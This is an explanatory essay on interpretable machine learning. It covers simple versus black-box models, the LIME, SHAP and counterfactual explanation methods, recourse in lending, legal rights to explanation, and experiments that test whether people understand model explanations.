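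Researchers disagree about how often using a simpler model reduces accuracy. Billa and colleagues did not test black boxes, but they cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) is more cautious, noting that models built to be easier to understand sometimes predict less accurately.

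In the results of *XNNTab* (2025), the gap between simple and complex models depends heavily on the dataset. Models are scored from 0 to 1, with every class given equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset, so much of the gap came from using an unsuitable kind of simple model. The tree still scored well below XGBoost, and it may have had too many branches for a person to follow.

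None of this refutes Rudin, who denies only that a trade-off is *necessary*, but it does mean that nobody can assume in advance that a simple model will be good enough. She proposes that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This fits the evidence well, because people could then compare the models for each decision.

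If the simple model is worse, the difference in expected utility shows by how much. Using "biopsy if x1" instead of the two-condition rule lowers the expected utility from 0.60 to 0.575 per patient. Rudin stresses that a false explanation does more harm when the stakes are high, but so does lost accuracy.

### What people do with a model they can see

Rudin's case would be stronger if people made better decisions with simple models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or did not. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Everyone saw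 the same apartments and, after rounding, the same predictions. In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001 in both experiments). Those who saw all eight weights were worst, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them.

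However, people did not follow the visible two-feature model significantly more closely than the hidden eight-feature one in any of the three experiments that tested this. This matters because on ordinary apartments people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The most surprising result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model weighted bathrooms so heavily that it priced the apartment at about $1.5 million, which was far too high.

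| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

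Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people were too busy with the weights to notice the odd number of bathrooms. People who had just worked out the model's high price may instead have stayed close to it. But in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the prediction, and the harm remained for people who saw no warning, which favours the first account. A clinic could apply these results by asking physicians for their own judgement before showing them the model, or by having the program flag unusual patients.

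The experiments do not settle whether a simple model is better than an explained complex one, because the "black box" was the same kind of simple model with its weights hidden, and nobody saw a post hoc explanation. Visible weights did help the researchers, who used them to predict which apartments the model would overprice. A developer who has time to look for faults may benefit from a simple model even if its users do not.

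People also find some kinds of simplicity more useful than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether one would be correct if a fact changed.

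New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds in all, compared with around 10 for greater length. Repeating conditions made little difference. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out each time. For example, "biopsy if x1 and x2" would probably be quicker to use than "biopsy if high-risk" with a separate line defining "high-risk" as x1 and x2. A penalty that only counts conditions doesn't account for these differences, so λ could be larger for new concepts than for repeated conditions.

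None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions. The results may therefore understate how hard such rules are for people who struggle with them.

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, studied decisions about whether a vehicle approaching a checkpoint is hostile, where speed matters more. They compared three aids that used the same three facts and gave the same answer as each other in every case: a short decision tree that could stop after any question, a full tree that always required all three questions, and a table of risks for all eight combinations. People learned the short tree much faster, applied it far more accurately under time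 pressure, and remembered it much better in a surprise test.

The table came with the instruction to shoot if the risk was above 50%. Someone who weighed the two possible mistakes differently could use the same table with another threshold, but if they were using the tree, they would need a new one.

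## What do feature scores and what-if examples tell a person?

Some organisations keep a complex model because no simple one predicts well enough, and others because they bought it and cannot change it. Either way, they can explain its outputs only afterwards. The two most common kinds of post hoc explanation are scores for the features and examples of what would have led to a different result. US lenders widely use feature scores to choose the reasons they give rejected applicants, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024).

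### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced, needs only the model's predictions, not its inner workings. It explains one case as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text.
2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
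4. Fit a simple formula to the predictions, so that it is most accurate for the copies with the largest weights.

The formula g is the one that minimises

sum over all copies z of [π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²] + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words in the formula. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

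Take the biopsy patient who has only x1, and suppose that each finding that differs from hers cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. The best formula is then

risk ≈ 0.04 + 0.38·x1 + 0.42·x2

This gives her a risk of 0.42, close to the model's 0.4. For a patient with only x2, it gives 0.46 instead of 0.2, a much larger error, because that patient differs from her on both findings and gets little weight.

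Rough scores can be enough for a developer to spot a flaw. In one test, a program that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of new messages. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The developer could see at once that the program would fail on messages from elsewhere.

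No weighted sum will fit well if the model's predictions change abruptly near the case. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests measuring the fit and showing it to the user. LIME also chooses its copies at random, so a second run may give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this uncertainty is too large to ignore.

### Dividing a prediction among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features by their Shapley values. These values, which appeared earlier as a measure of how important a goal is, come from game theory, where they divide a group's gains among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what the group gains when they join. This credit depends on who joined earlier, so a member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible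 orders.

In SHAP, the members are features and the gain is the change in the expected prediction when a feature becomes known. The score of feature i is

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S and i) − v(S)) ]

M is the number of features and |S| is the number in the set S. The expected prediction v(S) is the average over cases that match this one on the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

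Two findings can be learned in only two orders. For a patient with both findings, the expected risk starts at 0.40, the average for all patients. It rises to 0.65, the average for patients with x1, if we learn about x1 first, and to 0.55 if we learn about x2 first.

| Order | Expected risk | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0.40 → 0.65 → 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| x2, then x1 | 0.40 → 0.55 → 0.90 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
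| Average | | +0.30 | +0.20 |

The same calculation for a patient with only x1 gives +0.20 for x1 and −0.20 for the absence of x2. The two scores cancel out, so her risk of 0.4 equals the average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the average prediction add up to the prediction being explained, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME would produce the same scores if it used a particular set of weights.

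The proof does not determine how to calculate v(S) when features are correlated. Suppose x2 always accompanies x1, and the model uses only x1. Averaging over real patients gives x2 half the credit, although the model ignores it. Programs often treat the features as independent instead, which gives x2 no credit but requires the model's predictions for patients who could not exist.

### What the scores leave out

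SHAP scores do not show whether the risk is high enough to act on. For a patient with only x2, they are −0.30 for the absence of x1 and +0.10 for x2, so her risk of 0.2 is well below average. She should have a biopsy if her threshold is 0.15, but not if it is 0.5. The scores are the same in both cases, and someone who saw only these mostly negative scores would probably expect the advice to be "no biopsy".

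The scores also don't reliably show how the model's prediction would change if a finding changed. If the physician learns that a patient's positive test for x2 was faulty, she might subtract its score of 0.20 from 0.9 and go ahead with the biopsy at a risk of 0.7. But without x2, the model predicts a risk of only 0.4. The score of 0.20 is an average over the two orders and compares this patient with the average patient, so it does not measure the effect of removing x2 from this patient's record.

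Nor do the scores show whether changing a finding would affect the disease itself, since they explain only the model.

### What would have to be different?

A counterfactual explanation, such as "without x2, the model would have recommended no biopsy", answers the physician's question directly. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future, without requiring companies to reveal how their models work.

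The last of these aims requires more than a nearby case with a different result. A lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing features that they can act on. To find it, their method solves this problem:

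minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = "approve" and a in A(x)

Here x is the applicant's current record, a is a change to it, and A(x) is the set of changes she can make. This set excludes any change to her age. She can earn a doctorate but not lose one, and her number of credit cards must be a whole number.

Ustun and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the list that a refused applicant could receive. Making the changes in any one row would be enough to get the loan.

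| What to change | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of credit cards | 5 | 3 |
| Current debt | $3,250 | $1,000 |
| Savings account and retirement account | neither | both |

The cost function determines which changes count as small. Dollar amounts and numbers of credit cards have no common unit, so Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles. A cost of 0.2 means the applicant has to move at least one feature past 20% of the population.

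For models that add up weighted features, their method finds the easiest change or proves that none exists, in under a tenth of a second. The proof is important because a search that finds no change may have missed one. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) extends the check to any type of model by building the set of records that a person could reach.

In an audit of models trained on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the model's weights had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on recourse. Everyone had recourse under a weak penalty, but a strong one produced a model with fewer features that people could change. Some customers then had no recourse, and the median difficulty of recourse for the others nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan. Replacing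 it with one for recent defaults would restore recourse. A simple model can therefore leave people without recourse, though the researchers do not claim that smaller models always do.

The training data can matter too. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 with a model trained without anyone under 35, compared with 0.14 with a model trained on all ages.

These results depend on what researchers assume people can change. In the second audit, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependents. One 28-year-old's list therefore included raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) uses the same data but allows late payments to change only when something else does, such as income.

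Even when a what-if example gives a sensible target, it does not show people how to reach it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites Karimi and colleagues' argument that useful recommendations require knowledge of cause and effect. For example, an applicant might change jobs to earn more and then be refused for having a short employment history. She could also do exactly what the lender suggested, but the lender might have replaced the model by then.

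### Reasons that lead nowhere

A refusal letter based on feature scores may list reasons that give the applicant no way to get approved. Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that approves only people who are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. For a 65-year-old with less than that, SHAP attributes the refusal equally to age and savings. The letter would probably mention savings because she could seemingly improve them, but her age would still rule out the loan however much she saved.

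They propose a *responsiveness score*, the proportion of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. In another example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. He could reduce his loans to two, one or none. The model would approve him with two or none but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so its score is 1. Age has a score of 0.

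Cheon and colleagues tested explanations with up to four features on three lending datasets. On one dataset, a logistic regression refused 56% of applicants. For 77.3% of those refused, the SHAP explanation included no feature that could change the result on its own. With LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

These figures make the methods look worse than they are. Of the refused applicants, 22.2% could not get approval by any change and 36.8% would have had to change several features together. Even a perfect list could have helped only the other 41%, who could have succeeded by changing one feature. SHAP's list included a useful feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, or just over half of those it could have helped, and LIME's for 7.3%, or fewer than one in five. The simple step of leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure considerably, to 29.7%.

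A person who knows which feature to change may still not know which way or how far to change it. In a more detailed version of another dataset, one applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The model would have approved him at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get a loan only if she earned at least $581 less. An applicant told only to work on her "income" would try to raise it. The problem here is mainly with the model, and lenders could avoid it by using one in which a higher income never hurts an applicant's chances.

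### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. The biopsy patient with only x1 has a risk of 0.4 under every method in this table.

| Method | Score for having x1 | Score for not having x2 | Larger reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with the average patient | +0.20 | −0.20 | equal |
| Shapley values, compared with a patient who has neither finding | +0.30 | 0 | x1 |
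| LIME, similar patients count more | +0.38 | −0.42 | x2 |
| LIME, all patients count equally | +0.50 | −0.30 | x1 |

The zero in the second row is particularly misleading. It is correct because neither patient has x2, but a reader could easily wrongly conclude that x2 does not matter.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. This figure doesn't measure how often two methods disagree on a typical case.

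Tests of which explanation is the most faithful also disagree. One test removes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the prediction falls. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the prediction holds. Suppose either of two findings, x1 or x2, were enough for a high predicted risk, and a patient had both. An explanation that named only x1 would fail the first test, because x2 would keep the risk high, but pass the second, because x1 is enough on its own.

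Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) offer the best defence in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that a list of features or scores makes no definite claim until somebody decides what it means, so people should choose the test that fits the explanation's purpose. This accounts well for the table, where the first row compares her with an average patient and the third estimates what would happen if her findings changed slightly, so both can be right. But the defence works only if the reader knows which comparison the scores are based on, and a refusal letter with four short reasons does not include that information.

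*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. It treats explanations as one source of evidence to use alongside other checks. Agreement would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

When two features are so correlated that they carry almost the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change whenever the lender switches between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete, whatever method produces it. A lender could report a tie between the two features, which gives up some detail but is more honest than an arbitrary order.

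### Can scores answer what-if questions?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP scores can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change. For example, suppose two lending models use only income, and each gives an applicant a 30% chance of approval when the average is 50%. SHAP gives income a score of −0.20 in both. Yet near this applicant's income, the chance of approval could rise with income in one model and fall in the other. The score is the applicant's chance minus the average over all applicants, so it stays the same if differences between the models at other incomes keep their averages equal.

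The theorem covers every method whose scores add up to the difference from the average and which treats features separately when the model does. SHAP is one, and so is Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. For any score and any behaviour close to the case, there is a model that has both. A person who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces the limit

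sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when the first or the second behaviour is the true one. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

This result describes the worst case. It requires features with more than a few possible values and a type of model flexible enough to produce the bends the proof uses, as most neural networks are. It does not apply to the four-row biopsy table or to linear models, where all the common methods identify the effect of a change correctly. A defender of SHAP could reasonably reply that it may be much more reliable on the models people actually train than on those in the proof.

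Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked well on the images. So the problem the theorem describes does occur in ordinary networks, though not with every method.

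Another defence, and a fair one, is that SHAP divides up a prediction and was never meant to answer what-if questions. Even Cheon and colleagues accept that the features with the highest scores may be the main reasons for a refusal. But people do use SHAP to answer what-if questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that some entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the survival results.

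Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by changing the feature and looking at the new prediction. In one of the paper's examples, checking ten features thoroughly might take about 20,000 predictions. A bank can usually run that many, but an applicant with only a letter has no way to run them.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people they refuse the specific principal reasons, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. "Your score was too low" is not enough. Shanklin and colleagues explain that, under the official interpretation, lenders must accurately describe the factors they scored, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025,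 and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but lenders must still give accurate reasons. They do not have to tell applicants what change would get them a loan.

The rules on automated decisions in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply beyond credit, but only to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", request human review and contest the result. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed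 the result might be. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It also applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring. It does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is less clear whether a refused borrower must wait until December 2027 to use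 it.

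## How can one test whether people understand a model?

A lender can give a refused applicant accurate reasons and still leave her with a false idea of how the model works. Her understanding depends on how she interprets the explanation, so researchers have to ask people questions or watch them at work instead of inspecting the explanation. Which explanation does best can depend on the test.

### Tests with and without people

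In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged a model's interpretability by the rule "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation.

In an *application-grounded* test, real users do their real work. Physicians would decide on biopsies for actual patients, some with the explanation and some without, and researchers would count the diseases found and the unnecessary biopsies. This gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful in that clinic. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much an explanation written by a person would help, for comparison. Such tests are expensive, and the result may not hold for another clinic. They also do not prove understanding, since physicians might do better by obeying a good model.

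A *human-grounded* test uses people but simplifies the task. For example, researchers could teach 200 members of the public about findings x1 and x2 and ask them to predict the model's advice. They could vary one thing at a time, such as how long people have to read the explanation. The test shows whether people can get the information from an explanation when they try, but not whether a busy physician would make the effort.

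A *functionally-grounded* test involves no people and instead uses a number, such as how many conditions a rule contains, as a substitute for measuring their understanding. By that measure, "biopsy if x1 and x2" is better than a rule with five conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that people understand this type of model, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. The number is only as reliable as the experiments that support it, and Lage and colleagues found that a count of conditions misses much of what slows readers down.

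### What to ask

Several kinds of question can test whether someone understands the biopsy model. With the original utilities, the model recommends a biopsy only for patients with both findings.

| Measure | Example question | Correct answer | How to do well without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | A patient has only x2. What will the model recommend? | No biopsy | Always answer "no biopsy" |
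| Predicting the output after a change | A patient has only x1. What would the model recommend if she also had x2? | Biopsy | Assume that every change reverses the advice |
| Spotting errors | The model recommends a biopsy for this patient. Is that a mistake? | Yes, if she is healthy | Always answer "no" |
| Describing the model | How does x2 affect the risk? | It adds 0.1 without x1 and 0.5 with x1 | Repeat the words of the explanation |
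| Rating one's own understanding | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 5? | None | Choose a high number |

The first two measures, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, test *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, people have to find a change that would produce a given output.

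People can score high in forward simulation without understanding the model. Someone who always answers "no biopsy" is right about three of the four groups of patients. The model's advice is right for 80% of patients, so a specialist who knew nothing about the model, but diagnosed every patient perfectly and expected it to do the same, would predict its advice correctly 80% of the time.

The result of a test also depends on whether its questions are about the advice or the risk. A person who applied the earlier LIME formula to all four groups would predict the right advice every time but greatly overestimate the risk for patients with only x2.

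Counterfactual questions are better at exposing this kind of mistake, if some of them ask about changes that don't affect the advice. Adding x2 reverses the advice for a patient with x1 but not for a patient with neither finding. Someone who has learned only that "x2 is important" will probably get one of these two cases wrong.

Spotting a model's errors takes more than knowledge of the model. A physician who knew all four risks would still need other information, such as the fact that a test result was faulty, to tell which patients with both findings were healthy. Researchers sometimes measure people's ability to spot errors indirectly, by how often they follow the model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

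Descriptions are harder to score. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested people's understanding. In some of the experiments, people had to pick the most influential feature from a list or say how a feature affected the prediction. Chen and colleagues consider these questions a coarse test of what someone knows about a model. A person could correctly say that x1 has more influence on average than x2, yet fail to realise that x2 determines the prediction for anyone who has x1. When people describe a model in their own words, as in Anderson and colleagues' study of the tank game, someone must decide in advance which ideas deserve marks.

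### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can make forward simulation trivial. LIME's output includes its own estimate of the model's prediction, so a person who has it in front of her can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that prevents this:

1. Participants study 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
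2. They predict the model's outputs for new cases.
3. They return to the original 16 cases, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The explanations cover only the cases from steps 1 and 3, so none of them contains an answer. The measured effect is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. In the counterfactual version, participants saw a case, the model's output for it, and an altered copy. They predicted the output for the copy before and after reading an explanation of the *original*.

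Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that correct and incorrect outputs of each kind were equally common and half the alterations changed the output. In a biopsy test balanced this way, the perfect diagnostician and the person who always answers "no biopsy" would both score 50%. Participants had to answer every question, because letting them skip hard ones would have favoured methods whose explanations apply to only a few cases.

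The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers in total, and some took the test twice. One model classified film reviews as positive or not, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The study tested four kinds of explanation besides LIME. Anchor gives a rule that is almost always enough to produce the same output. The prototype method shows a similar known case. The decision boundary method changes the case step by step until the output changes, and the composite combines all the others.

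The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for reviews and incomes contain the same answers as the columns for new and altered cases, grouped differently.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
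| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME and p = 0.032 for the prototype method). Even these are weak evidence, because in 20 comparisons we would expect about one to be significant by chance. But the margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 5 points.

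Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants also had a second chance to study the examples. A group that studied them twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped. It probably helped little, since accuracy on new cases hardly changed for four of the five methods. Participants also could not look back at the examples while answering, and some said they had trouble remembering them, a problem a physician with the explanation on her screen would not have.

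An accurate explanation can be useless for predicting the model, as one of the altered reviews shows. The original called a film "bittersweet", and the model judged it positive. Anchor's rule was that this word alone was sufficient for that judgement. In the altered copy, "bittersweet" had become "teary" and two other words had changed, so the rule no longer applied. The model judged this copy negative, and people who had seen explanations of various kinds predicted this correctly in only 7 of 13 answers. Similarly, the rule "no biopsy if x1 is absent" is always true of the biopsy model, but doesn't help predict its advice for patients who have x1.

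### The disease, the model and the model's errors

Chen and colleagues concluded from their review that every measure of understanding concerns one of three things, which they write as functions of a case x:

- the task: f(x), the correct answer
- the model: g(x), the model's output
- the model's errors: z(x), which is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree

Suppose a patient has both findings but is healthy. The correct answer is "healthy", the model treats the patient as ill, and z is 1. A physician may be right about any of these and wrong about the others. But if there are only two possible answers and the physician can see the model's output, knowing whether that output is an error is the same as knowing the correct answer.

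Chen and colleagues argue that explanations alone can improve people's understanding only of the model:

1. The usual methods, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, calculate an explanation from the model alone.
2. When people cannot see the model's output, such an explanation can help them predict it.
3. When they can see the output, the explanation adds nothing about the correct answer, because the output is already the best answer that the model can give.
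4. A person who knows nothing about the subject can therefore do no better than accept the output, with or without an explanation.

They illustrate this with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If a program highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with the category "sports". But the alien cannot tell whether the connection makes sense, so it cannot catch the model's mistakes.

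*Complementary performance*, where a person and a system do better together than either does alone, therefore depends on what the person knows. Useful knowledge includes which features are relevant and which direction an effect should have. A manager may know, for example, that a prediction should not depend on someone's race. The physician with the faulty x2 result could catch the error only because she knew something that was not in the model.

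An explanation can also add to what people know. A model that detected fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This makes sense because the fakes were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. Someone who works this out can use the idea to judge reviews without the model. But people's beliefs can be wrong, and someone who trusted a false belief about a disease would reject good advice.

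The argument is weaker when the model outputs only yes or no. Suppose the clinic's program displays only "no biopsy", and an explanation adds that the risk is 0.4 for one patient and 0.1 for another. A physician who knew nothing about the disease could then see that the advice is four times as likely to be wrong for the first patient. She could rely on this only if somebody had checked the model's risks against the outcomes of real patients, and nobody can get that information about the disease from the model alone. Chen and colleagues recommend including such information in explanations, for example how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

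They also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction and a highlighted feature, both of which the researchers had made up. For 106 people, the researchers replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so this group could hardly use what they knew about incomes. They agreed with 71% of the predictions, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

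Seventy of the people who saw the real labels believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. They agreed with 91% of predictions when the explanation fitted these beliefs, for example when it highlighted education for a young person with a master's degree and a high predicted income. When the predictions were the same but the explanation highlighted age, they agreed with 84% (p = 0.017). So people use their own knowledge to judge an explanation. The experiment measured only how often they agreed, so it does not show whether this helps them catch errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

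### When people can ignore the explanation

Someone asked to predict a model's output must study the explanation, but a physician treating a patient can skip it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether this difference affects the results of evaluations. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. Its judgements were correct for 75% of the meals. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar to the one pictured, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

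In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained its answers by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the other experiment, people made their own judgments about the meals with the AI's advice. Among the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

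The prediction task also did not reveal an important difference between the explanations. When the AI's advice was wrong, people judged 63% of the meals correctly if they saw pictures of similar meals, compared with 48% if they saw ingredients. The pictures could make a mistake obvious. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar meals it showed were plates of fries.

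Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people avoid mental effort when they can. In a further study, they asked 11 people to judge the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. This fits the theory, but the group was very small.

The two main experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the people who predicted the AI's answers knew the true fat content, and the explanations were worded slightly differently. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but any of these differences could have contributed to it. Prediction tasks are still useful for finding explanations that people cannot understand even when they try, but a good result does not establish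 that an explanation will work in a clinic.

### Why ratings mislead

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them. In the experiment where people judged the meals, they rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.67 without explanations and 3.84 with them. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, although one was much better for catching errors. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 compared with 3.44), even though they missed more of its mistakes then.

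Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The composite explanations were among the highest rated in both datasets, but did not clearly improve predictions in either. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The study therefore found no evidence that ratings are useful, though they may have slight value. This agrees with what Towers and colleagues found in Pacman.

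One reason is that people rating their own understanding cannot account for mistakes they haven't noticed. A patient who has misread the risk formula may feel she fully understands the model until a question about x2 reveals her mistake.

People can even rate a false explanation above a true one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful explanations revealed it.

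High trust is therefore an ambiguous result. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

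On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that the explanations help people understand how AI works. The reported figures measure trust and intentions, so they do not test this claim. The importance of respect suggests that people may have appreciated receiving an explanation whether or not they understood it. Fewer appeals would be beneficial if the rulings were sound but seriously harmful if they were not. A better test would give some people a ruling with a mistake that the explanation reveals, such as a debt that belongs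 to somebody else. People who understood the explanation should be more willing to appeal that ruling than a sound one.

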